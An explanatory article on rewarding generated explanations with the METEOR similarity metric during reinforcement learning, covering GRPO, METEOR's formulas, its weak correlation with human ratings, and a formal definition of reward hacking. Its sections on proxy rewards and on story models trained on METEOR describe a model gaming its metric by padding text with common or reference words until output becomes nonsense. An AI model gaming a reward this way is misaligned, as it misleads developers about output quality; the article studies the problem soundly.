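# Rewarding explanations with METEOR alongside label accuracy in reinforcement learning

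## Training a model to give a label and an explanation

In explainable classification, a language model reads an input, such as a forum post, and returns a label from a fixed list with a few sentences justifying it. Developers often train such models in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example outputs. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The label is easy to score. One way to score the explanation that takes little compute is METEOR, a formula from machine translation research that measures how many words a text shares with a stored reference. Rewarding METEOR may not improve explanations, because a model could also raise the score just by filling its text with the reference's vocabulary.

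### The task and its readers

Suppose a gardening forum bans adverts and wants a model to sort posts into "advert" and "not advert". One training example, with a possible output, might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Post | My tomatoes doubled in size after two weeks of GrowFast. Message me for 20% off! |
| Gold label | advert |
| Reference explanation | The post praises a named product and offers readers a discount, so it promotes a sale rather than sharing gardening advice. |
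| Model's output | Label: advert. Explanation: The writer names a brand and invites people to ask about money off, which makes this a sales pitch told as a personal story. |

The gold label is the class that counts as correct. The reference explanation is a stored text written by a person or another model. During training, the output receives a label reward if it gives the correct class and an explanation reward for the sentence that follows the label.

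Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) already used this format in *e-SNLI*. They had crowdworkers explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained networks to output both the relation and an explanation. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) study hateful and propagandistic memes, a task closer to the forum example, in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. Their model writes a private reasoning trace, then the label, then the explanation, so the label is fixed before the explanation begins. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) puts the explanation before the decision, so the reward for a correct decision also favours explanations that lead to one.

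Readers need different things from these explanations. A moderator with a long queue wants to see quickly whether the label is correct. A clinician wants the findings that support a suggested diagnosis. Someone appealing a decision, such as the tomato grower whose post the forum took down, wants to know the actual reason for it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

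Two further qualities, informativeness and clarity, are less contentious. An explanation is informative if it gives enough relevant detail and clear if the reader can follow it. Clarity therefore depends on the audience. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* gives a reward of 1 when an explanation for consumers reads at or below eighth-grade level on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, and 0 otherwise.

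The qualities used to judge explanations differ between papers, and the same word can mean different things. Kmainasi and colleagues have raters score informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness, but they use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning rests on content observable in the meme. An explanation could pass that test even if the model based its label on something else. The evaluation prompt in *Learn Before You Judge* (2026), another project on hateful memes, lists informativeness, readability, soundness and persuasiveness, none of which is faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters could not judge this kind of faithfulness anyway, because if people understood the model, "interpretation would be unnecessary". Comparing the explanation with a reference cannot measure it either, since whoever wrote the reference was justifying the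 gold label and could not see how the trained model worked.

### Why the explanation gets a similarity score

A program can check a label by comparing two strings, but it can't check an explanation this way, because people who agree on a label still give different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the explanations for 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing to a logical conflict or noting that the text never mentions something. For 613 of the items (61.2%), explanations of the same label fell into more than one kind. One person can also give different reasons for the same label. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared each annotator's explanation for a textual premise with their explanation for a picture. In 157 of 850 pairs, the label stayed the same but the reason changed. The 850 pairs came from items picked because the pattern of disagreement had shifted,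 so this share is not a reliable estimate for ordinary data.

Annotators' explanations vary more in wording than in reasoning. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, measured how many two-word sequences the explanations shared. The overlap was 11.53% in one dataset and 10.26% in the other when all four annotators chose the same label, and 9.96% and 8.99% when their choices covered all three labels. This kind of overlap therefore changes little with whether annotators agree on the label.

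For example, the model explains the tomato post well, but the only words its explanation shares exactly with the reference are "the", "and" and three instances of "a". In contrast, every word of the following sentence occurs in the reference, but the sentence supports the wrong label: "The post praises a named product and offers readers gardening advice, so it promotes sharing rather than a sale."

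Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU, an overlap metric based on the share of the output's word sequences that occur in a reference, was unreliable for evaluating explanations. They had three human explanations for each test item, and scoring one against the other two gave 22.51. Their model scored 22.40. But when they graded the model's explanations by hand, on the 80 of the first 100 test items where it had the label right, they found 34.68% correct.

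BLEU was useless as an absolute grade, but it ranked the three hand-graded models in the right order. BLEU rose from 22.40 to 24.14 to 27.58, while hand-graded correctness rose from 34.68% to 49.8% to 64.27%. However, none of the three models had been trained on BLEU, which would no longer be true if the metric were used as the reward.

The references may be faulty too, and a model that matched a faulty one would still score well. *WT5?!* (2020), which also used BLEU to score generated explanations, reports an example from one dataset. The answer to a question about what one fills with ink to print was "printer", and the reference explanation was "health complications".

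Developers still use overlap metrics for practical reasons. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics are natural candidates for a reward because they exist to stand in for human judgement. Overlap metrics are also fast. Kmainasi and colleagues sample 16 outputs for each meme and train for five passes over the 8,500 training memes in their English dataset. If every meme comes up in every pass, that makes about 680,000 explanations to score, too many for people to read.

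### Reinforcement learning on text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns these probabilities. In each round, the model samples several outputs for a post, a program scores each one, and an update changes the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring outputs more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less probable. The scoring program can be any function that returns a number, even one with no useful derivative, such as the word-counting procedure METEOR.

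Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. If no output contains a readable label, every label reward is zero and the model can't learn from them. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example outputs until it has learned the format and has a rough grasp of the task. On their Arabic propaganda memes, Kmainasi and colleagues got a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones) of 0.33 without SFT and between 0.56 and 0.60 with it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 70.9% without SFT and roughly 73% with it, so skipping SFT must have mostly hurt performance on the rarer classes. These results come from a single random seed.

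Developers also use the SFT model to limit how much the model changes during reinforcement learning. They penalize drift from the SFT checkpoint by subtracting a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, from the training objective. A larger multiple keeps the text closer to what SFT taught but leaves the model less room to change in ways that increase the reward.

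Kmainasi and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output *i* is

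$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Take four explanations of the tomato post under a single similarity reward:

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | +0.20 | +1.41 |

The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.141. Training makes output 4 more likely and output 1 less likely, and affects the other two only through the KL term. The exact values depend on how the standard deviation is calculated, a convention that *OR Else* (2026) flags. The sample standard deviation divides by three here instead of four, which shrinks the advantages of outputs 1 and 4 to −1.22 and +1.22.

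Now let the rewards be 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41. The advantages are the same as before, ±1.41 and two zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so a difference of 0.01 in word overlap, which no reader would notice, affects training as much as a difference of 0.2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for right-or-wrong answers, where questions with little variation in correctness get extra weight. One proposed remedy is to drop the division, but this weakens the signal from hard questions that the model answers correctly only occasionally.

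In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an output receives that output's advantage, so an update pushes the probabilities of the label and the explanation in the same direction. This matters when several rewards are added together. A clipping rule limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. With the clip range of 0.2 that Kmainasi and colleagues chose, raising the probability of a token in a well-scored output brings no further gain once it is 20% above its value at sampling. The KL term limits the model's total drift across updates. *DeepSeekMath* set the KL coefficient at 0.04, and Kmainasi and colleagues set it at 0.05.

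### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

When METEOR is used to reward explanations, it is a proxy reward, a measurable score that training optimises in place of the quality people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, for instance the proxy and the true one. The two are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

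$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. The toy example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher reward to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth more to the owner.

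The main theorem applies to decision processes with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. It concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, which means, roughly, that around some policy one can nudge all the action probabilities slightly in any direction and stay inside the set. If two reward functions are unhackable and non-trivial on such a set, they must be equivalent. "Non-trivial" means that neither reward gives all the policies the same value, and "equivalent" means that both rank the policies identically. The theorem holds because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two linear functions do not increase in exactly the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic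 does not avoid this result, because those sets also contain open sets. On a finite set of policies, however, every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it, as in the robot example.

A language model fits the conditions loosely at best. Its vocabulary and output length are finite, but a network cannot adjust its probabilities independently after every possible beginning of a text, so the policies it can reach may well contain no open set. The reward is still hackable, because one bad pair of policies is enough. A policy that always writes the good explanation of the tomato post and one that always writes the scrambled sentence form such a pair.

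When the theorem's conditions hold, it implies that if a non-trivial metric ranks policies even slightly differently from readers, some change of policy will raise the score and lower the quality as readers judge it. It does not imply that a short run will make that change when it starts from an SFT checkpoint and a KL penalty keeps it close to that checkpoint. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable metric is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

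*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is easier to apply to an actual run. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when the policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For an explanation model, the natural base policy is the SFT checkpoint, so applying the definition requires readers' ratings of explanations from before and after reinforcement learning. A run that raised METEOR but left those ratings unchanged would not count as hacking under this definition, although it would under the broader one that includes unchanged quality.

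## What METEOR measures and how well it matches human ratings

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR for machine translation, where BLEU was then the standard metric. BLEU does not directly measure recall, which is how much of the reference occurs in the output. Banerjee and Lavie considered recall extremely important because it reflects how much of the content a translation covers. They also wanted a score that worked for single sentences. BLEU combines its results for word sequences of different lengths so that a single zero makes the whole score zero, which happens easily in a short text. METEOR avoids this problem, so it is more practical than BLEU as a reward for an explanation of one or two sentences.

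### From matched words to a score

METEOR first pairs words in the output with words in the reference. It pairs identical words, then remaining words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and then remaining synonyms. It finds synonyms using WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Two words count as synonyms if any sense of one shares a group with any sense of the other, even if neither text uses those senses. Each word can belong to only one pair, so an output that repeats "discount" five times gets one match if the reference contains the word once.

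Let the output have $h$ words and the reference $r$ words, with $m$ matches between them. Precision is $P = m/h$ and recall is $R = m/r$. METEOR combines them as

$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P} = \frac{10m}{h + 9r}.$$

Substituting the definitions of $P$ and $R$ gives the second form, which shows that an extra word lowers the score only slightly. An unmatched word in the output adds 1 to the denominator, while a match adds 10 to the numerator. An explanation with $P = 0.5$ and $R = 0.9$ covers most of the reference, and although half its words are unmatched, it gets $F = 0.83$. One with $P = 0.9$ and $R = 0.5$ has few unmatched words but leaves out half the reference, and it gets 0.52.

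So far word order has played no part. To include it, the algorithm groups the matches into chunks, which are runs of matched words that stand next to each other in the same order in both texts. The fewer chunks there are for a given number of matches, the smaller the penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = 0.5 \times \left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^3, \qquad \text{score} = F \times (1 - \text{penalty}).$$

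Banerjee and Lavie give the example of the output "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". The six matched words form two chunks, and the score is 0.85. If there are several references, METEOR scores the output against each one separately and uses the best score.

The next table applies the formula to three outputs, each compared with a 20-word reference.

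| Output | Matches | Chunks | F | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference with one "not" inserted | 20 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.0005 | 0.99 |
| A sound 20-word paraphrase | 8 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| The reference's words, so scrambled that every match is its own chunk | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of an explanation, yet it lowers the METEOR score by less than 0.01. The scrambled text is unreadable but scores higher than the accurate paraphrase.

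The two explanations of the tomato post show the same pattern. The good one has 24 words and the reference has 21. Stemming adds "names"/"named" and "sales"/"sale" to their five exact matches. That makes seven matches in seven chunks and a score of 0.16, to which a chance synonym match might add a little. The sentence that rearranges the reference to support the wrong label has 19 matches in six chunks and scores 0.90. (These examples count matches between function words such as "the", as Banerjee and Lavie's own example does. In their experiments, the exact matcher skipped a list of such words.)

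### Meteor 1.5

The constants 10, 9, 0.5 and 3 came from trial and error on development data. Later versions made them adjustable. Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe version 1.5, which uses

$$F = \frac{PR}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha)R}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \gamma\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{m}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ reproduces the 2005 formula. Version 1.5 also matches phrases from a table of paraphrases, and it weights matches by type and words by whether they are function or content words. A word counts as a function word if it makes up more than 0.1% of a large training text, and as a content word otherwise.

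| | 2005 | Meteor 1.5, English |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (weight on recall) | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| $\beta$ (exponent of the penalty) | 3 | 0.20 |
| $\gamma$ (largest possible penalty) | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Weight of content and function words | equal | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Weight of exact, stem, synonym and paraphrase matches | 1, 1, 1, no paraphrases | 1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Score of the copy with "not" | 0.99 | 0.62 |
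| Score of the sound paraphrase | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Score of the scrambled reference | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The last three rows for version 1.5 assume that exact matches are spread evenly over content and function words. The order of the three outputs stays the same, and the scrambled text now scores more than twice as high as the paraphrase.

The choice of METEOR version mostly changes the scale when comparing finished systems, but it changes what a model learns when the score is being optimised. Under the 2005 formula, a synonym counts as much as the reference's exact word. Under version 1.5 it counts 20% less, so training pushes the model towards the exact wording. Version 1.5 also gives a content word three times the weight of a function word, which strengthens the incentive to list keywords. "Not" is common enough in English that it almost certainly counts as a function word, so it gets the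 smaller weight even though it can reverse the meaning of an explanation.

The exponent also affects how much the score rewards better word order. With $\beta = 3$, a paraphrase whose eight matches form five chunks instead of six scores 11% higher. With $\beta = 0.20$ it gains only 5%, because the penalty is already close to its maximum and hardly changes until the matches form long runs. If a model starts with scattered matches, version 1.5 therefore rewards it less for improving its word order and relatively more for adding matches.

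The versions also differ in how much they penalize padding. If every match has full weight, $F = m / (\alpha r + (1-\alpha)h)$, and an extra word raises $F$ on average whenever its chance of producing a new match exceeds $(1-\alpha)F$. At $F = 0.4$, this threshold is 4% with the 2005 constants and 6% with the English constants of version 1.5. It is 12% with Denkowski and Lavie's "universal" constants, which have $\alpha = 0.70$ and are meant for languages without their own set. A training report that gives only the name "METEOR" doesn't specify which version or constants were used.

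Denkowski and Lavie chose the universal constants so that METEOR's scores would agree as closely as possible with 101,099 human judgements of which of two translations was better. This worked well for translation. On Russian, which they had kept out of the tuning data, METEOR's agreement with human rankings was nearly double BLEU's. But unlike two good translations of a sentence, two good explanations of a label don't have to say the same thing.

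### Comparisons with human ratings of explanations

Researchers usually test a metric by having people rate texts and calculating the correlation between the metric's scores and those ratings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Most of the studies below use Spearman's correlation, which compares only how the scores and the ratings rank the texts.

METEOR's correlation with human ratings is much higher for whole-system averages than for single texts. In Banerjee and Lavie's Chinese data, the correlation was 0.964 across the average scores of seven translation systems, but only 0.331 for single sentences. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels out most of the errors, which may also be why BLEU could rank the three e-SNLI models correctly. A reward scores one output at a time, so the sentence-level correlation is the relevant one.

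The largest study of explanations here is *e-ViL* (2021), which covers four models that answer questions about images or judge whether a sentence fits an image. Crowdworkers first did the task themselves, then judged whether each explanation justified the answer, on a four-step scale from "no" to "yes". The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who got the task wrong. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, instead had people write explanations of three small diagrams of cause and effect, such as one linking clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. Other participants rated these explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity.

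*Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2022) used the same two scales for model-written explanations of why a tweet is implicitly hateful. This study is the closest to the moderation task. The most recent study, *BenGER* (2026), covers solutions to German law problems, which are reasoned arguments rather than short justifications of a label.

| Study | Texts | Raters | METEOR's correlation | METEOR's rank |
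|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e-ViL* | 3,566 | three crowdworkers per text | 0.288 | 2nd of 10 |
| Clinciu and colleagues | 142 | 56 people, at least three per text | informativeness 0.09, clarity 0.21 | last of 11, joint 7th of 11 |
| Huang and colleagues | 68 | three research assistants | informativeness 0.29, clarity 0.17 | 7th of 11 on both |
| *BenGER* | 45 | graders who did not know the author | 0.72 (Pearson) | 1st of 3 |

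METEOR does best in *BenGER*, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, against 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE. On the 15 solutions written by language models it reached 0.78, against 0.59 for BERTScore, which compares vector representations of words. With only 45 texts in total, the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 runs from about 0.54 to 0.84, so the lead over BLEU could easily be chance. *BenGER* also compared METEOR with grades from a language model and found correlations of 0.45 over 6,959 solutions from one collection and 0.28 over 6,365 from another.

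The result in *e-ViL* is also favourable in relative terms. METEOR was practically level with BERTScore (0.293) and ahead of every other overlap metric. But its correlation depended heavily on the dataset:

- On VQA-X, which has everyday questions about photographs, it was 0.438, the highest of all the metrics.
- On e-SNLI-VE, where the model judges whether an image supports a sentence, it was 0.186.
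- On VCR, which asks about film scenes and requires common sense, it was 0.113.

Many explanations in VQA-X are trivial. One can guess that someone is surfing "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the picture. When there is one obvious thing to say, an explanation that doesn't use the reference's words probably doesn't say it. Explanations in VCR are more speculative, and *e-ViL* suggests that METEOR correlates less with human ratings there because there are more valid ways to explain the same answer. The quality of the references may also contribute. Raters answered "no" or "weak no" for 8.6% of the reference explanations in VQA-X, 12.1% in VCR and 17.2% in e-SNLI-VE. But reference quality can't fully explain the differences, since VCR has better references than e-SNLI-VE and a lower correlation.

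Hateful posts and memes seem closer to VCR than to VQA-X, because the explainer has to state what the post only implies. Huang and colleagues' correlation of 0.29 between METEOR and informativeness is higher than this similarity would suggest, but with 68 texts the confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.50. They had started with 100 explanations and dropped those on which the raters could not reach a consensus. When they told the model which group a tweet targeted, its average METEOR score was 47.6 out of 100, compared with 34.0 without that information. This result supports METEOR, because naming the right target is part of a good explanation of hate speech. The raters may also have preferred these explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

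METEOR matched human ratings least well in Clinciu and colleagues' study, and one pair of their examples shows why. "The grass is getting wet" got 1.5 out of 7 for informativeness and a METEOR score of 0.20. Another explanation of the same diagram, which traced the wet grass back through the rain and the sprinkler to the clouds, got 7 out of 7 but a METEOR score of only 0.15. Noisy ratings alone cannot explain METEOR's poor result, because BLEURT, a neural network trained to compare a text with a reference, reached a correlation of 0.39 with the same ratings. BLEURT also led in Huang and colleagues' study, with 0.50 for informativeness, but it fell behind METEOR in *e-ViL*, so no metric was best in every study.

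Other work reports similar results. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore matched human ratings well on the grammar of explanations but clearly differed from them on sufficiency and conciseness. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) examined whether BLEURT could replace a user study. According to the summary in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), automatic metrics did not appear to correlate with the human scores. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a broader review of text metrics, says that studies often report no correlation or inconsistent correlations.

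Researchers still use these scores. *Rule2Text* (2025) uses METEOR, BLEU and ROUGE to evaluate explanations of logical rules, although its own language-model judge had a correlation of 0.69 with human raters. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses BLEU and BERTScore to compare explanations with human-written ones, and cites earlier work that treats such similarity as a sign of plausibility.

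### Why the correlation can fail under optimisation

A correlation of 0.29 is weak, but mild selection by METEOR could still produce slightly better explanations. Suppose METEOR scores and quality are normally distributed with this correlation. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on METEOR, so its expected quality is 0.29 × 1.77, or about half a standard deviation above the mean. With Clinciu and colleagues' correlation of 0.09, the expected gain would be only 0.16 standard deviations.

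This calculation assumes that the outputs resemble those that people rated. Reinforcement learning moves the outputs in every round towards whatever raises the score, including kinds of text absent from the rated sample.

On Banerjee and Lavie's Arabic data, recall alone had a correlation of 0.334 with human ratings, and the full METEOR score had 0.347. On their Chinese data, the figures were 0.320 and 0.331. Recall therefore correlates with human ratings almost as well as METEOR does, but it would be useless as a reward because a text that listed every word in the dictionary would get full marks. None of the translation systems produced such a text, so this flaw did not lower the correlation. Similarly, the penalty for scattered matches improved the correlation by only 0.007 on one dataset and 0.004 on the other, because ordinary translations are seldom scrambled. Without the penalty, an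 optimiser would soon produce scrambled text that scored well.

Even with precision and the penalty included, METEOR can score a jumble of words higher than a sound paraphrase. If a 100-word jumble contains all 20 words of a reference, with no two of them in sequence, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1. $F$ is then 0.71 and the score is 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the sound paraphrase.

A model doesn't see the reference while it writes, so it can't assemble this jumble deliberately, but it can learn which words references tend to contain. Explanations of adverts will often include "post", "product" and "promotes". Under the 2005 formula, adding a word to the sound paraphrase raises its expected score if the word has at least a 6% chance of a new match, even when that match would form a separate chunk. Many stock words would have that chance, whether or not they fit the post.

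METEOR can correlate with human ratings because both rise with explanation length. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found a correlation of 0.458 between an explanation's word count and its human ratings. In ordinary texts, longer explanations may simply contain more reasons. They also have more chances to match the reference, so METEOR and the ratings could rise together even if METEOR measured nothing about the reasons themselves. Once a model pads its explanations to gain recall, the extra length no longer adds reasons, and the correlation can disappear. Length might also account for part of METEOR's high correlation in *BenGER*, where long solutions have more room to cover the required points.

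A large sample does little to reveal rare poor explanations that score well on METEOR, because rare cases barely change a correlation. Adding one explanation to the 3,566 in *e-ViL* that is three standard deviations above the mean on METEOR and three below it on quality would lower the correlation by about 0.003. In a training run, the same explanation would score above its group's average and become more likely in the next round.

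GRPO also compares several explanations of the same input, whereas *e-ViL* and Huang and colleagues correlated scores across different inputs. Clinciu and colleagues come closest to GRPO's setting because they had dozens of explanations for each diagram. Within the three diagrams, METEOR's correlation with informativeness was 0.11, −0.04 and 0.16, none significantly different from zero. Different people's explanations probably vary more than 16 samples from one fine-tuned model, so the correlation within a GRPO group could be even lower. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) found that the strength of such correlations depended closely on how much the translations varied in quality. When a group's explanations are all about equally good, differences in METEOR mostly reflect wording, and GRPO scales them up to the usual size when it divides by the standard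 deviation.

Some changes in quality do not affect the METEOR score. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) compared variants of the best model from *e-ViL* and found that one added information that neither the image nor the text supported. METEOR and BERTScore did not reveal the difference. If such additions happen to include a few more of the reference's words, training will reinforce them. When METEOR is the only reward, this can continue until the explanations become nonsense, as happened with the stories in the next section.

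## Stories trained on METEOR alone

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *No Metrics Are Perfect*, trained a small network to write stories about photographs, using a single automatic metric as the only reward in each run. When that metric was METEOR, the score rose by more than five points on a 100-point scale, but the stories stopped making sense.

The network receives five photos from a Flickr album and writes about one sentence for each. Its training data came from VIST, which Huang, Ferraro and colleagues collected from crowdworkers and described in *Visual Storytelling* (2016). For each album, two workers each chose at least five photos and wrote a story about them, and three others each wrote a story for one of those two selections. The five reference stories can have little in common. For photos of a boy and a girl with backpacks, one story is about a brother and sister looking forward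 to their first day of school, and another is about siblings making up after a quarrel.

METEOR was a reasonable metric to try. Huang, Ferraro and colleagues had compared three metrics with human ratings of 3,000 stories. For each story, five people rated whether they would like to share their own photos with a story like it. METEOR had the highest correlation with these ratings, 0.22, compared with 0.08 for BLEU. But people had written all 3,000 stories, so the ratings did not cover the kinds of text that a model optimised for METEOR might produce.

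METEOR also did poorly in a later comparison that included machine-written stories. In *Learning to Rank Visual Stories from Human Ranking Data*, Hsu, Chu and colleagues (2022) collected pairs of stories about the same photos. On pairs where at least four of five raters agreed which story was better, METEOR gave that story the higher score 48.1% of the time, compared with 51.1% for random guessing. GRPO also relies on comparing texts written for the same input.

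### Training on one metric at a time

Wang and colleagues used an existing image network to turn each of five photos into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, combined the five lists, and another wrote a sentence for each photo from a vocabulary of 9,837 words. The model first learned to imitate about 40,000 human stories. Policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, then made stories with high METEOR scores more likely.

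The table gives average scores on the test albums. BLEU-1 counts single words that occur in the references, and BLEU-4 also counts matching runs of up to four words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr, a metric from image captioning, gives little weight to phrases that are common in the dataset. The last column comes from a human test described below.

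| Training | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
| METEOR reward | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 | not tested |
| ROUGE reward | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr reward | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
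| Learned reward (AREL) | 63.8 | 14.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

Training on METEOR alone raised METEOR from 34.8 to 40.2 and BLEU-1 from 62.3 to 68.1, and ROUGE-L also rose. A developer who tracked only those three metrics would have missed that BLEU-4 fell by half and CIDEr dropped from 8.7 to 1.2. The output that Wang and colleagues print includes the lines "They were to be a of the. They were to be in the."

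The ROUGE run also ended in nonsense. Its printed example repeats "we the was a. and to the" five times. ROUGE-L rose from 29.7 to 33.8, while METEOR fell from 34.8 to 27.0 and BLEU-4 and CIDEr fell to zero. Checking METEOR would have revealed this failure, but checking ROUGE-L would not have revealed the METEOR run's failure, so a second overlap metric is an unreliable check on the first.

### Why common words can raise METEOR

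Wang and colleagues conclude that the METEOR model was gaming its metric, but they do not test which part of METEOR made this possible. The following explanation is an inference from METEOR's matching rules.

METEOR gives credit for single words, and any story of about 40 words contains many that have nothing to do with its subject. Wang and colleagues print one 41-word reference story about a meal. The nonsense output has 38 words and no word for food, but 11 of its words match the reference exactly: "the", "a" and "and" twice each, and "of", "to", "we", "they" and "great" once each. They also print a sensible 28-word story that a model wrote for the same meal, about delicious food at a restaurant, which has only 10 exact matches.

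Having several references also helps a string of common words score well. Only the best-matching reference counts, so just one of the five stories needs to be plainly worded. Naming something in the photos is riskier, because a model that writes "cake" may get no credit for it if the references say "dessert", while "the" is almost certain to match.

The penalty for scattered matches should discourage such text, but in the 2005 version it reduces the score by at most half. Using word pairs such as "to be" and "in the" also avoids part of the penalty. The BLEU scores fit this account. BLEU-2, which needs only pairs of words, fell from 38.2 to 35.0, while BLEU-3 fell from 22.5 to 15.4 and BLEU-4 fell by half.

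Wang and colleagues do not state which version of METEOR they used. Denkowski and Lavie (2011) introduced the distinction between content and function words in version 1.3, and version 1.5 gives function words a lower weight. Under these weights, padding with "the" would still raise the score, but more slowly. The lower weight reduces the gain from a matched function word and the penalty for an unmatched one in the same proportion, so the chance of a match above which an extra word raises the expected score stays the same.

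### The BLEU and CIDEr runs

Training on BLEU or CIDEr barely changed the automatic scores. CIDEr fell slightly, from 8.7 to 8.1, when it was used as the reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to sparse rewards. Many stories score almost zero on both metrics, including sensible ones like the restaurant story, which has a BLEU-3 score of zero. When most samples score close to zero, the reward provides little information about which stories are better.

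Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained a captioning network with CIDEr as the reward and raised its CIDEr score from 90.9 to 106.3. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L also rose, as did METEOR, from 24.1 to 25.5. These scores all measure overlap with reference captions, so they do not prove that readers would prefer the new captions, but there was no sign of the collapse seen in the METEOR stories. A likely reason is that captions of one photo describe the same visible things, so the references agree more. METEOR's correlation with ratings of explanations was likewise highest on VQA-X, where there is often one obvious thing to say.

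Wang and colleagues ran a Turing test on 150 of the stories. Five workers judged each pair of stories, one human and one machine-written, and were asked which was human. They mistook the CIDEr model's story for the human one in 13.8% of judgements, compared with 22.4% for the imitation model. The gap is more than four standard errors if all 750 judgements per model are independent, and about two if the five workers on a pair always agreed.

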